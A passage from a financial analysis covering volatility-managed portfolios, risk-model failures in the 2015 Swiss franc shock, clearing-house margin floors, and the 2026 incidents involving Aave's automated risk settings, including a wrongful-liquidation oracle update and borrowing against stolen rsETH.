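Trading costs are a second obstacle, because resizing positions every month requires a lot of trading. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024) confirmed both problems for single strategies in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*. From 1977 to 2020, after costs and using only information available at the time, the market alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.433 with scaling and 0.519 without.

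They then combined nine strategies in one portfolio and gave each a weight of

weight = a + b ÷ (market volatility in the previous month)

with separate values of a and b for each strategy, neither of which could be negative. The combined portfolio reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.062 after costs, against 0.940 for one with weights that did not respond to volatility. Part of the gain came from cheaper trading. When one strategy has to sell a share that another has to buy, the orders cancel and nobody pays to trade. The portfolio also took costs into account when choosing its weights, and it could reduce some strategies sharply in volatile months while leaving others almost unchanged.

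Two other findings suggest that part of the trouble comes from re-estimating too many things at once. When DeMiguel and colleagues fixed the mixture of scaled and original versions at half each and measured volatility over six months instead of one, the number of single strategies with a significant gain rose from three to five out of nine. *Beyond Volatility Timing* (Xu, 2026) examines the volatility target, which earlier studies had repeatedly recalculated from past data. In a crash, the recalculated target rises along with estimated volatility, even though the crash is no evidence that the owner wants more risk. The higher target slows the cut in exposure. If estimated volatility goes from 1% to 3%, a fixed target of 1% cuts the position to a third, but a target that has risen to 1.5% cuts it only to half.

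The simplest rule of this kind only ever cuts risk. Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd (2026), in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios*, tested it on a conventional portfolio of 60% US stocks and 40% bonds from 2006 to 2026. Each month, the investor sets

share invested = the smaller of 1 and (7% ÷ estimated annual volatility)

and keeps the rest in cash. The volatility estimate uses the last 11 trading days. After trading costs, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.56 to 0.71 and the worst fall from a previous peak shrank from 33.7% to 16.9%. The annual return dropped from 8.1% to 7.1%.

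Some of that protection came from holding cash, which averaged 18.7% of the portfolio. A portfolio that always held 18.7% in cash would have returned roughly 6.9% a year, with a worst fall of about 27%. Adjusting the cash share to volatility therefore accounts for about ten percentage points of the reduction in the worst fall, and for very little of the return. The result also looks better than it should because Devanathan and colleagues chose the 11-day window after trying several lengths on the same data. Scaling did not help equally in every period, and from 2011 to 2016 the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 0.99 with or without it.

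| Portfolio and period | Sharpe ratio without scaling | Sharpe ratio with scaling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market, 1926–2016, in hindsight | 0.42 | 0.51 | Cederburg and colleagues |
| US market, from 1936, mixture chosen in real time | 0.46 | 0.42 | Cederburg and colleagues |
| US market, 1977–2020, mixture chosen in real time, after costs | 0.519 | 0.433 | DeMiguel and colleagues |
| Nine strategies combined, 1977–2020, in real time, after costs | 0.940 | 1.062 | DeMiguel and colleagues |
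| 60% stocks and 40% bonds, 2006–2026, cuts only, after costs | 0.56 | 0.71 | Devanathan and colleagues |

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk, but an owner may mainly want an agent to stay near the level of risk she chose. Scaling does better by that standard. In Devanathan and colleagues' data, the fixed portfolio's volatility ranged from about 4% in the calmest year to more than 20% in the most turbulent, while the scaled version stayed between about 4% and 12%. Scaling works because volatility usually persists for weeks or months, so even a noisy estimate from recent days helps predict volatility over the next few. To choose the best mixture, an investor must also predict returns, which is much harder.

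Volatility can also be estimated from option prices, which reflect what traders expect as well as what has already happened. Bozovic (2024) reports that scaling by the VIX, an index of expected US stock volatility derived from options, earned higher returns after costs than scaling by past variance. Reschenhofer and Zechner improved portfolios of several strategies by combining past volatility with option-implied volatility.

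### The Swiss franc on 15 January 2015

These tests used prices that were free to move, whereas from September 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs by promising to buy as much foreign currency as necessary. The exchange rate settled just above that floor and hardly moved. On 15 January 2015 the SNB abandoned the floor, and the euro fell from 1.201 to 1.028 francs, or 14.4%, by the European Central Bank's daily reference rate. Central Banking's *VAR limits* reports that the euro briefly fell much further, by almost 40% within minutes.

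Danielsson (2015), in *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, calculated what six standard models would have forecast for a €1,000 position. A companion data page with the same title (2015) gives their forecasts day by day. The table shows the 99% one-day VaR.

| Model | VaR for 15 January, before the fall | VaR for 19 January, two trading days later |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially weighted average (0.94) | €1.59 | €89.36 |
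| GARCH, a model in which volatility responds to recent returns | €1.71 | €123.48 |
| GARCH with more frequent extreme returns | €2.10 | €218.01 |
| Plain average over 1,000 days | €11.42 | €16.19 |
| Extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the largest losses | €13.90 | €15.89 |
| Historical simulation, based on the worst 1% of the last 1,000 days | €14.04 | €14.90 |

The actual loss on €1,000 held against francs was about €144, ten times the highest forecast for that day and 90 times the lowest.

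On a day when the price does not move, the weighted average multiplies the previous variance by 0.94, so VaR falls by about 3%. VaR had fallen from €1.93 to €1.59 in the seven trading days before the SNB's announcement. Then one return of −15.55% (the models use logarithmic returns) added 0.06 × 15.55² = 14.5 to the estimated variance. The square root of 14.5 is 3.8%. Multiplying this by 2.33, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99%, gives a VaR of about €89.

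Suppose a trader accepts a 1% chance of losing more than €1,000 in a day and sizes her position by VaR. Using the weighted average, she could have held €629,000 on 15 January and would have lost about €91,000. Using historical simulation, she could have held €71,000 and would have lost about €10,000. Both losses far exceeded €1,000, but the weighted average, which responded faster to recent data, led to a loss nearly nine times as large.

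### Was the old estimate better?

A rough test suggests that freezing her risk estimate would not have helped the trader much. The companion page also gives forecasts from data ending in December 2012, more than a year into the floor. Historical simulation gave €14.98 then and €14.04 in January 2015, so freezing that estimate would have made almost no difference. The weighted average gave €3.22 at the end of 2012, which was twice the updated figure but still far too low.

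How far back the data went mattered more. The 1,000-day window still included the turbulent months of 2011 before the floor. With a 500-day window, which covered only the floor period, historical simulation gave €6.82. If the floor had lasted until the autumn of 2015, the 1,000-day window would also have covered only the floor period and failed in the same way, even though the danger of a break was no smaller.

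An old estimate can therefore beat an updated one, but only if it comes from a period when the danger was visible, as it was for the franc in 2011. Business Insider's *Foreign Exchange* (2015) recalls that when the SNB intervened that year, analysts called the franc's sudden fall a "20-standard-deviation move", and people used similar language about its jump in 2015. Two such moves within four years are good evidence that the standard deviation was the wrong measure of risk.

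Danielsson argues that basic economics would have been a better guide than any of these models. The SNB was holding the rate at 1.20 only through increasingly costly purchases, so it might stop, and if it did, a large jump was inevitable. He distinguishes perceived risk, which models infer from past prices, from actual risk, which is always present but hard to measure. The floor reduced perceived risk without removing the actual risk.

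But even a trader who understood this could have gone wrong by relying on VaR. If she thought there was an even chance that the floor would break within a year, the chance on any one trading day was about 0.28%. Adding this possibility to the weighted-average model would have raised the 99% VaR only from €1.59 to about €1.67, because 99% VaR ignores the size of losses on the worst 1% of days. If she expected a fall of 14.4%, the CVaR for those days would have risen from less than €2 to about €41. A simpler safeguard is a hard limit based on the size of the jump. If she could afford to lose €10,000 and thought a fall of 20% possible, she would have held no more than €50,000 of euros, however quiet the market was.

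Danielsson says that after the fall the fast models vastly overstated the remaining risk, because the jump had already closed the gap between the artificial rate and the market's price. He goes a little too far in saying that the jump revealed nothing about future risk in the franc, since the end of the floor also let the rate move freely. On 16 January the euro fell by another 1.5%, a loss of almost €15 on a €1,000 position. That was slightly more than the VaR from historical simulation for that day and nine times the VaR from the weighted average on the eve of the announcement, but far less than €89. A trader who sized her positions by the weighted average would have held her largest position just before the jump and one of her smallest just after it.

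### How brokers lost money

Retail currency brokers let clients trade with borrowed money against a small deposit, or margin. US rules allowed a deposit of as little as 2% on major currencies. On a €1,000 position that is €20, which was more than every VaR forecast for 15 January and far more than the €1.59 from the weighted average. But a client who had bought euros lost €144, which used up the deposit and left the client owing the broker €124.

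Many brokers pass their clients' trades on to banks and must pay the banks in full, even if the clients don't pay what they owe. Brokers normally limit this risk by automatically closing a client's position before the deposit is used up, but that requires somebody to trade with, and the rate had already jumped past the prices at which positions should have been closed. FXCM, one of the largest retail brokers, said that its clients owed it about $225 million, and it survived with a $300 million rescue loan. The British arm of Alpari, another broker, became insolvent. Large banks fared better. According to *VAR limits*, they insisted that their other defences had been adequate even though their VaR models had not.

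A trader who expected the floor to break could have exploited these settings. With the euro just above 1.20, selling it against the franc risked little as long as the SNB kept buying, and low margins allowed a large position with a small deposit. Traders on the other side were relying on the SNB's promise, while their brokers held deposits that didn't allow for the promise ending.

### Margin floors at clearing houses

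A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a financial contract and pays the one who is owed money if the other defaults. Each day it collects variation margin from the side that lost money and passes it to the side that gained. It also collects initial margin, which is collateral that should cover further losses while the clearing house closes a defaulting member's positions. Clearing houses usually calculate initial margin from estimated volatility, so it falls in calm markets and rises in turbulent ones, when members find cash hardest to raise. Members who cannot raise the cash may have to sell assets, which makes markets more volatile, as in August 2007.

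Article 28 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 153/2013 requires clearing houses to limit this effect by using at least one of three tools:

- They can add a buffer of at least 25% to the calculated margin and let members use it up temporarily when calculated margins are rising sharply.
- They can give observations from stressed periods a weight of at least 25% in the calculation.
- They can set a floor, so that margin never falls below the level implied by volatility over the past ten years.

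Suppose a clearing house's model gives a margin of €100 on a contract in calm conditions and €300 after volatility triples. The margin would be €300 if based only on stressed observations and €160 if based on ten-year volatility. The last column of the table applies the same tools to €1,000 held against francs on 15 January 2015. It starts from €1.59, the figure from the weighted average, and replaces both the stressed and the ten-year figures with €11.42, from the 1,000-day average.

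| Tool | Margin in calm conditions | Margin after volatility triples | Extra collateral due | Margin in the franc example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 | €300 | €200 | €1.59 |
| 25% buffer, fully released | €125 | €300 | €175 | €1.99 |
| 25% weight on stress | €150 | €300 | €150 | €4.05 |
| Ten-year floor | €160 | €300 | €140 | €11.42 |

(For simplicity, the stress row blends two margin figures instead of reweighting individual observations.)

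The ranking of the tools depends on the assumed numbers. If ten-year volatility implied a margin of only €110, the floor would raise the margin less than the buffer does. But only the buffer nearly disappears when the current estimate is close to zero, as in the franc example, because it is a percentage of that estimate. The other two tools use data from outside the calm period. Even so, none of the margins in the last column comes near the €144 loss. These tools smooth changes in margin, but a clearing house still needs stress tests for jumps that are not in its data.

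The ten-year floor is also re-estimated, though slowly, because its window moves forward every day. By February 2020 the window no longer included the 2008 crisis, so a clearing house that relied on this tool alone could have entered the pandemic with a lower floor than it had two years earlier. Stress observations that the clearing house chooses to keep do not expire in this way, but someone has to decide which episodes still matter.

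### March 2020 and the cost of a floor

In March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic reached Western markets, initial margin at clearing houses worldwide rose by about $300 billion. Variation margin peaked at $140 billion on 9 March. Both figures come from *Review of margining practices*, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international standard-setting bodies published in 2022. The European tools address only initial margin. Variation margin reflects losses that have already happened, and a clearing house that delayed collecting it would be lending money to the losing side in the middle of a crisis.

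The rise in initial margin does not prove that the tools failed. They do not bind clearing houses outside the EU in the same way, and the worldwide total cannot show how much larger the increase would have been without them. A more basic limitation is that every tool in the table ends at €300 after volatility triples. A floor reduces the margin call by collecting part of the money earlier. To reduce it further, a clearing house would have to cap margin during the crisis and accept less protection against defaults. Some automated lending systems instead limit how far a risk setting can move in a single update.

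The main objection to floors is that they tie up collateral when markets are calm. In the example, the ten-year floor takes an extra €60 per contract. If providing that collateral costs a member 1% a year and the next crisis is five years away, the total cost is €3. The member then has to find €60 less during the crisis, so the floor pays for itself if raising that sum in a panic would cost more than €3, for instance by forcing the member to sell assets at more than 5% below their value. If the crisis is 15 years away, the discount has to exceed 15%, which is much less likely for government bonds than for illiquid assets. Higher margins may also persuade some firms to hedge less or to trade outside clearing houses. But a member's forced sales also impose losses on others, which its own costs leave out, and this strengthens the case for a floor.

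In *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin requirements* (2016), Murphy, Vasios and Vause of the Bank of England found that all the tools help to some extent, but that how well they work depends on how a clearing house calibrates them. After March 2020, Murphy and Vause proposed judging each tool by how much it reduces sudden margin increases and how much it raises average margin over the whole cycle. By that standard, a uniform 25% buffer has no special justification, because a buffer that suits a contract whose volatility seldom doubles may be far too small for one whose volatility can rise tenfold.

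More recent international work has focused on making margin calls easier to predict. In January 2025, the Basel Committee and the same two bodies published ten proposals on initial margin in cleared markets. Under these proposals, clearing houses would, among other things, give members tools to simulate their margin under different market conditions, disclose how strongly their models respond to volatility, and set clear rules for when staff may override a model. A member with such a tool could calculate before a crisis how much cash it would need if volatility tripled, and hold that amount in reserve even if the clearing house did not require it.

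## Aave: a lending system that automated its risk parameters

Aave, a system for lending cryptocurrency, limits how far some of its risk settings can move in one update, much as European rules limit how low a clearing house's margin can fall. It had three different failures or near-failures in early 2026. In February, an automated interest-rate setting fell during a shortage of funds. In March, an update limit caused about $26 million of wrongful liquidations. In April, an attacker borrowed about $193 million against stolen collateral, under a fixed limit that did not reflect how the collateral might be stolen.

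### How Aave lends

Aave runs on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer funds automatically. Depositors put a currency into a shared pool and earn interest, and borrowers take currency out after depositing something else as collateral. Nobody checks a borrower's income or identity, so collateral is the pool's main protection. Holders of the AAVE token vote on the rules as a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which pays outside firms for advice on risk.

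A loan-to-value (LTV) limit caps what a borrower can take out, as a share of the collateral's value. If the debt later passes a slightly higher share, the liquidation threshold, anyone may repay some of it and receive collateral worth the same amount plus a bonus. The health factor measures how close a borrower is to that point:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

A loan can be liquidated once its health factor falls below 1. Someone who owes $93 against $100 of collateral, with a liquidation threshold of 95%, has a health factor of 1.02, so the loan can be liquidated if the collateral loses just over 2% of its value. If the collateral becomes worth less than the debt before anyone liquidates the loan, the shortfall is bad debt, and depositors lose that amount unless someone else covers it.

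Aave allows such narrow margins only when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. The main example involves ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Owners can stake ether, which means locking it up to help run the network in return for a yield. Several projects issue tokens that represent staked ether, including wstETH. A borrower can deposit wstETH, borrow WETH (ether in a form that suits smart contracts), exchange it for more wstETH, and repeat, which traders call looping. A looper with $10 of her own money and $90 of debt holds $100 of wstETH. The borrowing pays off only while the loan costs less than staking earns.

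Utilisation is the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out. At 100%, depositors cannot withdraw, and liquidators cannot take seized ether out of the pool. To discourage this, Aave raises the interest rate slowly up to a chosen level of utilisation, the kink, and steeply above it:

rate above the kink = slope 1 + slope 2 × (u − u_k) ÷ (1 − u_k)

Here u is utilisation and u_k is the kink. At the start of February 2026, the WETH pool on Core, Aave's main market on Ethereum, had a kink of 92% and a slope 1 of 2.35%. With a slope 2 of 20%, borrowers would pay 2.35% a year at the kink and 22.35% at full utilisation.

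### From fixed settings to Risk Agents

Aave used to change settings like these by vote. It later let appointed advisers, the Risk Stewards, make limited changes without a vote, and then let software make some of them. One setting it automated was slope 2 for WETH on Core, which had been fixed at 20%.

Chaos Labs, then Aave's main risk adviser, argued for automating Slope2 in *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025). When a large depositor withdraws, a fixed slope makes the borrowing rate jump at once. Loopers often have a profit margin of only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so they rush to unwind, while new deposits arrive slowly. A large depositor could exploit the jump by withdrawing part of her money, pushing utilisation past the kink, and earning the higher rate on the rest. Chaos Labs also argued that static settings become outdated as markets change.

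Its replacement raises the slope gradually for as long as utilisation stays above the kink:

s(t+1) = s(t) × exp(k × φ × Δt)

In this rule, s is slope 2, Δt is the time since the last step, k sets how fast the slope grows, and φ is (u − u_k) ÷ (1 − u_k), which runs from 0 at the kink to 1 at full utilisation. Once utilisation falls back below the kink, the rule multiplies the slope by exp(−λ × Δt), where λ sets how fast the slope decays. Chaos Labs promised a minimum and a maximum "enforced mechanically, not heuristically", and started WETH at 8%.

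It did not publish the value of k for WETH. If k made the slope double every day at full utilisation, the slope would take about 32 hours to climb from 8% to the old 20%. With utilisation halfway between the kink and 100%, the climb would take about 63 hours. This gradual rise gives borrowers time to close their positions in an orderly way, but depositors may have to wait longer for their money.

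LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, supported the plan but doubted that gradual pressure would make borrowers repay gradually. In repayment data from June to August 2025, it found that borrowers tended to repay in waves when the rate crossed particular levels. When the WETH rate crossed 4% a year, repayments were 4,013 WETH per hour higher.

At the end of 2025 Aave moved its automated settings to a common system of Risk Agents, described in Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *Chaos Risk Agents* (2025). These agents follow programmed rules and are not language models. Chaos Labs' software calculates a new value outside the blockchain and publishes it in a contract. Other contracts check that enough time has passed since the last change and that the new value is within the permitted range, then apply it. They cannot check whether the calculation was sensible. The DAO can revoke an agent's permission.

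The table gives some of the update limits from *AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* and *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* (2026).

| Setting | Largest automatic change |
|---|---|
| Slope 2 for WETH on Core | 4 percentage points every 8 hours, later 1.5 |
| Caps on total deposits and loans in several smaller markets | 30% every 3 days |
| Reference exchange rate in the price cap for wstETH and similar tokens | 3% every 3 days |
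| LTV limits for Pendle tokens, which are claims that mature on a fixed date | 0.5 percentage points every 3 days |
| LTV limit for rsETH, another staked-ether token | None, as only people could change it |

With a limit of 4 points per update, raising slope 2 from 8% to 20% takes three updates, the last at least 16 hours after the first. Before the launch, LlamaRisk's *Slope2 Parameter Adjustments for Risk Oracle Deployment* recommended a limit of 6 to 8 points so that the agent could respond decisively in a crisis.

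### February 2026: a slope that fell under stress

The first serious test came within months. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) reconstructed it from blockchain records.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February, 07:00 | Utilisation passed the 92% kink | 8% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | The agent cut the slope, with utilisation at 95.42% | 6.5% |
| 7 February, 03:00 | The agent made its first increase | 8.36% |
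| 7 February, 11:00 | The slope reached its peak for the month | 9.75% |
| 7 February, 15:00 | Chaos Labs moved the kink to 94% and slope 1 to 2.45% | 9.75% |
| 14 February, 15:00 | After several days of cuts to the slope, utilisation passed the new kink | 6.73% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | Utilisation reached 99.85%, after one depositor withdrew about $139 million | 6.73% |
| 16 February, 10:00 | The agent raised the slope, 43 hours after utilisation passed the kink | 9.15% |

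At the worst moment, borrowers paid 9.01% a year. The formula's maximum rate, at full utilisation, was 2.45% + 6.73% = 9.18%. The maximum would have been 10.45% with the slope at 8%, and 22.45% with the old fixed slope. LlamaRisk also counted 125 consecutive hours with the slope below 8%, although the dates it gives add up to 101 hours.

LlamaRisk saw the agent depart from its published design in three ways: the agent cut the slope when the rule called for an increase, set the slope below the promised floor, and left it unchanged for days while utilisation was high. Because the agent's internal settings were secret, LlamaRisk could not tell whether Chaos Labs had set a different floor or the software had malfunctioned. LlamaRisk asked for a full account and suspected that the limit of 4 points every 8 hours was constraining the agent.

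That suspicion does not fit the data well. The largest increase was 2.42 points, from 6.73% to 9.15%, so the size limit never applied. The 8-hour wait may explain the gap between the two increases on 7 February, but not a 43-hour delay.

### Chaos Labs' defence

Chaos Labs told LlamaRisk that the cut to 6.5% was deliberate. It considered 8% a starting value that it could change as conditions changed. Staking yields were falling and the queue to stake ether was getting longer, so loopers were already under pressure. Higher borrowing costs would have done little to keep the pool solvent and might have made many of them sell at once. That would have lowered the prices of staked-ether tokens and weakened the collateral behind other loans.

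It gave two reasons for the long periods without a change. The agent ignored adjustments below a minimum size, and utilisation was close to the kink for much of the time, so the rule called for little movement. Before the second spike, the staking queue had passed 60 days and some restaking tokens showed early signs of losing their normal price, so the algorithm had slowed the growth of the slope by design.

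Chaos Labs also noted that the pool had no bad debt, token prices held, and there was no disorderly unwinding, even though depositors had withdrawn more than 600,000 ETH since 2 February and borrowers' debt had fallen by only about 340,000 ETH. Moving the kink had added a temporary buffer of only about 62,000 ETH, so most of the adjustment came from borrowers and depositors. Chaos Labs rejected the charge that the agent had departed from its specification but agreed to report more about the agent's inputs and decisions.

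The economic part of this defence is plausible. Suppose staking earns 2.5% a year, roughly its yield at the end of 2025, and the looper has $10 of capital and $90 of debt. At 95.42% utilisation and a slope of 6.5%, she pays 5.13% interest and, after staking income, loses capital at a rate of 21% a year. With a slope of 8% she would pay 5.77% and lose 27%. With the old slope of 20% she would pay 10.9% and lose 73%, or 0.2% a day. In all three cases looping loses money, and the borrowing rate is above the 4% at which LlamaRisk had seen borrowers leave. The cut to 6.5% therefore made much less difference than the earlier decision to start from 8% instead of 20%.

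The good result is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how borrowers would have reacted to a steeper slope, and a pool can come through one shortage without bad debt even under a poor policy. The bad-debt figure also leaves out the effect on depositors, who could withdraw almost nothing at 99.85% utilisation. On 16 February, Chaos Labs itself recommended raising the WETH slope from 8% to 14% on a different market, in *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (2026). Conditions there may have been different, but the advice shows that Chaos Labs did not think a steeper slope was always dangerous that month.

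LlamaRisk has the better case on the minimum. The post that set the starting values described them as each market's minimum, and the original plan stated that the slope would always stay within fixed bounds. If Chaos Labs could lower the minimum whenever it judged that conditions called for it, then 8% was another re-estimated setting rather than a hard limit, and the DAO could not know who would re-estimate it or when.

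### 10 March 2026: an update that went halfway

The March failure involved a cap on prices. As staking rewards build up, one wstETH becomes worth slowly more ether, and by March 2026 it was worth about 1.229. If an attacker could inflate that exchange rate, even briefly, he could borrow against value that did not exist. Aave therefore limits the rate it will accept:

maximum rate = stored rate × (1 + allowed yearly growth × years since the stored date)

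If the market rate is above this maximum, Aave values the collateral at the maximum instead.

If the stored rate stays fixed, the cap becomes looser over time because it grows faster than the actual rate. In *Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles* (2025), Chaos Labs gave an example with actual growth of 3.1% a year and allowed growth of 9.68%. An attacker could eventually have inflated the rate by as much as 9% before reaching the cap. Monthly updates would have limited the gap to about 0.7%, which was a good reason to automate this setting.

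The DAO activated the new agent on the morning of 10 March, and the agent made its first update about two hours later, at 11:46 UTC. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains what went wrong. The stored rate was 1.1572, and the software tried to replace it with 1.2282, the actual rate seven days earlier. That was a 6.1% increase, but the update limit was 3%, so the stored rate rose only to 1.1919. The limit did not apply to the stored date, which changed to seven days earlier. The formula then treated 1.1919 as the exchange rate from a week earlier, added a week's growth, and produced a maximum of about 1.1939, so Aave undervalued every wstETH by 2.85%.

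The next table compares the actual update with three alternatives, assuming allowed growth of 9% a year and real growth of 0.07% a week.

| Update | Stored rate | Stored date | Maximum rate | Effect with a market rate of 1.229 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 1.1572 | More than a year earlier | Above 1.26 | None |
| Full update of both values | 1.2282 | 7 days earlier | 1.230 | None |
| Limited rate with a matching date | 1.1919 | About 10 months earlier | About 1.28 | None |
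| Limited rate with the new date (actual) | 1.1919 | 7 days earlier | 1.194 | Undervalues wstETH by 2.85% |

The old stored rate and date were safe together, as were the intended new ones. The harm came from limiting changes to the rate but not to the date. A looser limit would not necessarily have prevented it. The 2025 plan's limit of 5% every 14 days would have let the stored rate rise to 1.2151, still too low for the new date.

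Borrowers with a health factor below about 1.03 could now be liquidated, although nothing had happened to their collateral. Bots liquidated them within two minutes. According to Rekt's *Aave*, the update had taken effect one block after Chaos Labs' software submitted it, without human review. The Risk Stewards corrected the price just over four hours later.

In a follow-up to its *Post-Mortem* (2026), Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the software but described the failure as a narrow edge case. The exchange rate normally rises by 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a 3% limit leaves ample room for regular updates. The limit was too tight here only because nobody had updated the stored rate for more than a year. But the agent was built to replace stale values, so its first update was bound to start from one. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) points out that the failure was entirely predictable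 from the contract's rules. A trial run on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed it, as would checking that the new maximum was above the current market rate.

Chaos Labs planned to add that check, with a margin for expected growth. It also planned to calculate a date to match whatever rate the limit allowed, and to have people handle changes that would otherwise need many steps. LlamaRisk suggested a more general test of what would happen if a new agent made the most extreme update its limits permit, to be done before the agent starts work. For this agent, such an update would have caused a mass liquidation.

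LlamaRisk had an interest in the argument because it was asking for the power to co-sign changes to risk settings. When Chaos Labs later left, Aave lost much of its automation because the firm owned the software. In May 2026 token holders backed a proposal by LlamaRisk (2026) to take over the work and build a replacement that the DAO would own and outsiders could verify.

### Why the March figures differ

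Published reports on the March liquidations give several figures for affected accounts and damages, but most of these figures measure different things. Chaos Labs counted 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026) counted 47 liquidations, 20 on Core and 27 on a second market called Prime. An account can be liquidated more than once, so both counts can be right.

The $26 million figure is the size of the loans involved. Liquidators repaid $26.6 million of debt and took $27.6 million of collateral. LlamaRisk put the borrowers' loss at only $1.03 million, of which $761,000 came from the undervaluation and $267,000 from liquidation bonuses.

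Chaos Labs said liquidators gained about 499 ETH. TokenLogic's *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) put borrowers' losses at about 512 ETH, because the borrowers had also paid 13 ETH in fees to Aave. At the ether price that day, 512 ETH was worth $1.06 million, within 3% of LlamaRisk's figure.

Aave proposed to refund the borrowers in full. The update had been visible to other traders before it took effect, and one of them paid to place a liquidation immediately after it. Aave recovered most of that payment, 141.6 ETH. After further recoveries, TokenLogic put the net cost to the DAO at about 317 ETH.

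### 18 April 2026: borrowing against stolen rsETH

The April loss involved a setting that no agent controlled. Kelp, another crypto project, issues rsETH, a token representing ether that helps run Ethereum and secure other services. Aave let rsETH holders borrow up to 93% of the token's value, with a liquidation threshold of 95%.

The limit had reached 93% in two stages. TokenLogic's *rsETH LTV & LT Update* first recommended raising it from 92.5% for users borrowing wstETH, to match competing tokens. In November 2025, Aave Chan Initiative's *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance* (2025) proposed letting rsETH holders on Core borrow WETH under the same limit. Discussion was still under way on 31 December, so the change took effect in early 2026.

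Aave Chan Initiative, which drafted many of the DAO's proposals, expected the change to attract up to $1 billion of rsETH and put idle WETH to use. LlamaRisk saw little extra risk. Chaos Labs reported that rsETH typically traded about 0.1% below its intended value and, at worst, 0.4% below it over a year. By that measure, the 5% margin between the liquidation threshold and the full value of the collateral looked ample. On 9 April 2026, LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended raising the cap on rsETH deposits on Core from 480,000 to 530,000 tokens, based on user behaviour, trading liquidity and the concentration of holdings.

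Nine days later, an attacker stole rsETH from the bridge connecting Ethereum to other blockchains. For every copy of rsETH on another blockchain, Kelp kept one original locked in a contract on Ethereum. When a holder destroyed a copy, a message released the original. The attacker forged such a message, and Kelp's settings required only one verifier to approve it. The contract then released 116,500 rsETH, although nobody had destroyed any copies. After Kelp secured some of the remaining tokens, 40,373 originals were left to back 152,577 copies.

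Aave's contracts treated the stolen tokens like any other rsETH. The attacker deposited 89,567 of them, worth $221 million, and borrowed WETH and wstETH worth $193 million. An honest borrower would repay the loan to get the collateral back, but the attacker had no reason to.

Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) estimated the bad debt under two assumptions about how Kelp would share the shortfall.

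| Who bears the shortfall | Fall in the value of rsETH | Aave's bad debt | Largest share of a WETH pool lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rsETH holders equally | 15.1% everywhere | $123.7 million | 9.5%, on Mantle |
| Only holders on other blockchains | 73.5% there, none on Ethereum | $230.1 million | 71.5%, on Mantle |

Aave loses less if all holders share the shortfall, because each loan's collateral in excess of its debt then absorbs part of it. If the loss falls on fewer loans, it far exceeds their excess collateral.

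Aave's emergency team began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft, but the attacker had already borrowed. Depositors rushed to withdraw, and utilisation in several WETH pools reached 100%. The Risk Stewards then cut slope 2 to 1.5% on four smaller markets and to 3% on Core. A rule based only on utilisation and time would have raised slope 2. Higher rates could not have made the attacker repay, and they would have pushed honest loopers towards liquidation. This supports Chaos Labs' argument from February that the right rate depends on why utilisation is high.

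Aave and other firms organised a joint recovery effort, and Aave's advisers proposed contributing 25,000 ETH, about $58 million, from the treasury, as index.vn's *aave to allocate 25000 eth for kelp dao exploit recovery* (2026) reported. Another proposal to Aave's token holders was to liquidate the attacker's position without taking money from the people who insure Aave's pools. By 18 May rsETH holders could redeem their tokens again, according to LlamaRisk's *Risk Stewards* (2026), which recommended returning slope 2 on Core to 6%, its level before the theft. On the same day Sandmark's *Aave Restores WETH Collateral Limits as rsETH Recovery Effort Gains Ground* (2026) reported that Aave had restored the borrowing limits for WETH, after the funds it held had fallen by $6 billion.

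### Would market data have helped?

Re-estimating the rsETH limit from recent prices would almost certainly not have helped. As with the Swiss franc before January 2015, the price was stable until the arrangement behind it failed. The worst price gap in the year before the failure was 0.4%, so an agent that set the limit from that figure might have allowed more borrowing. The advisers had already come to favour higher limits based on data on liquidity and demand.

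A lower fixed limit would have reduced the damage. For a maximum loan against $100 of rsETH, ignoring liquidation costs, a 15.1% fall in the token's value leaves about $8 of bad debt at a 93% limit and none at a 75% limit. A 73.5% fall leaves about $67 at 93% and $49 at 75%. But a 75% limit would have reduced a looper's maximum position from about 14 times her capital to four times, which would have driven away much of the business that the 93% limit was meant to attract.

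The useful evidence was in the bridge's settings. A contributor to the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026) found that 17 of Kelp's 18 routes from other blockchains relied on the same single verifier. For 381 days before the theft, anyone could have read the setting for the route that the attacker used, and Kelp added another single-verifier route only 17 days before the theft. Picking out the decisive fact afterwards is easier than knowing in advance which of many technical details to monitor. Still, when Chaos Labs supported the earlier increase to 93%, it named several extra risks of restaking but justified the increase with data on volatility, liquidity and supply.

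Even an agent that monitored the bridge would have needed enough time to act. At the pace Aave allowed for Pendle tokens, half a point every three days, lowering the limit from 93% to 75% takes 36 updates over 105 days. That is fast enough for a weakness that lasts a year, but too slow once a theft has begun. A freeze can take effect immediately. It blocks new loans without closing old ones, so a mistaken freeze does less harm than a wrongful liquidation. A later proposal, *Aave Risk Framework*, includes both automated guardians that can freeze a market and minimum bridge settings for any token that moves between blockchains.

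## Language-model trading agents in rising and falling markets

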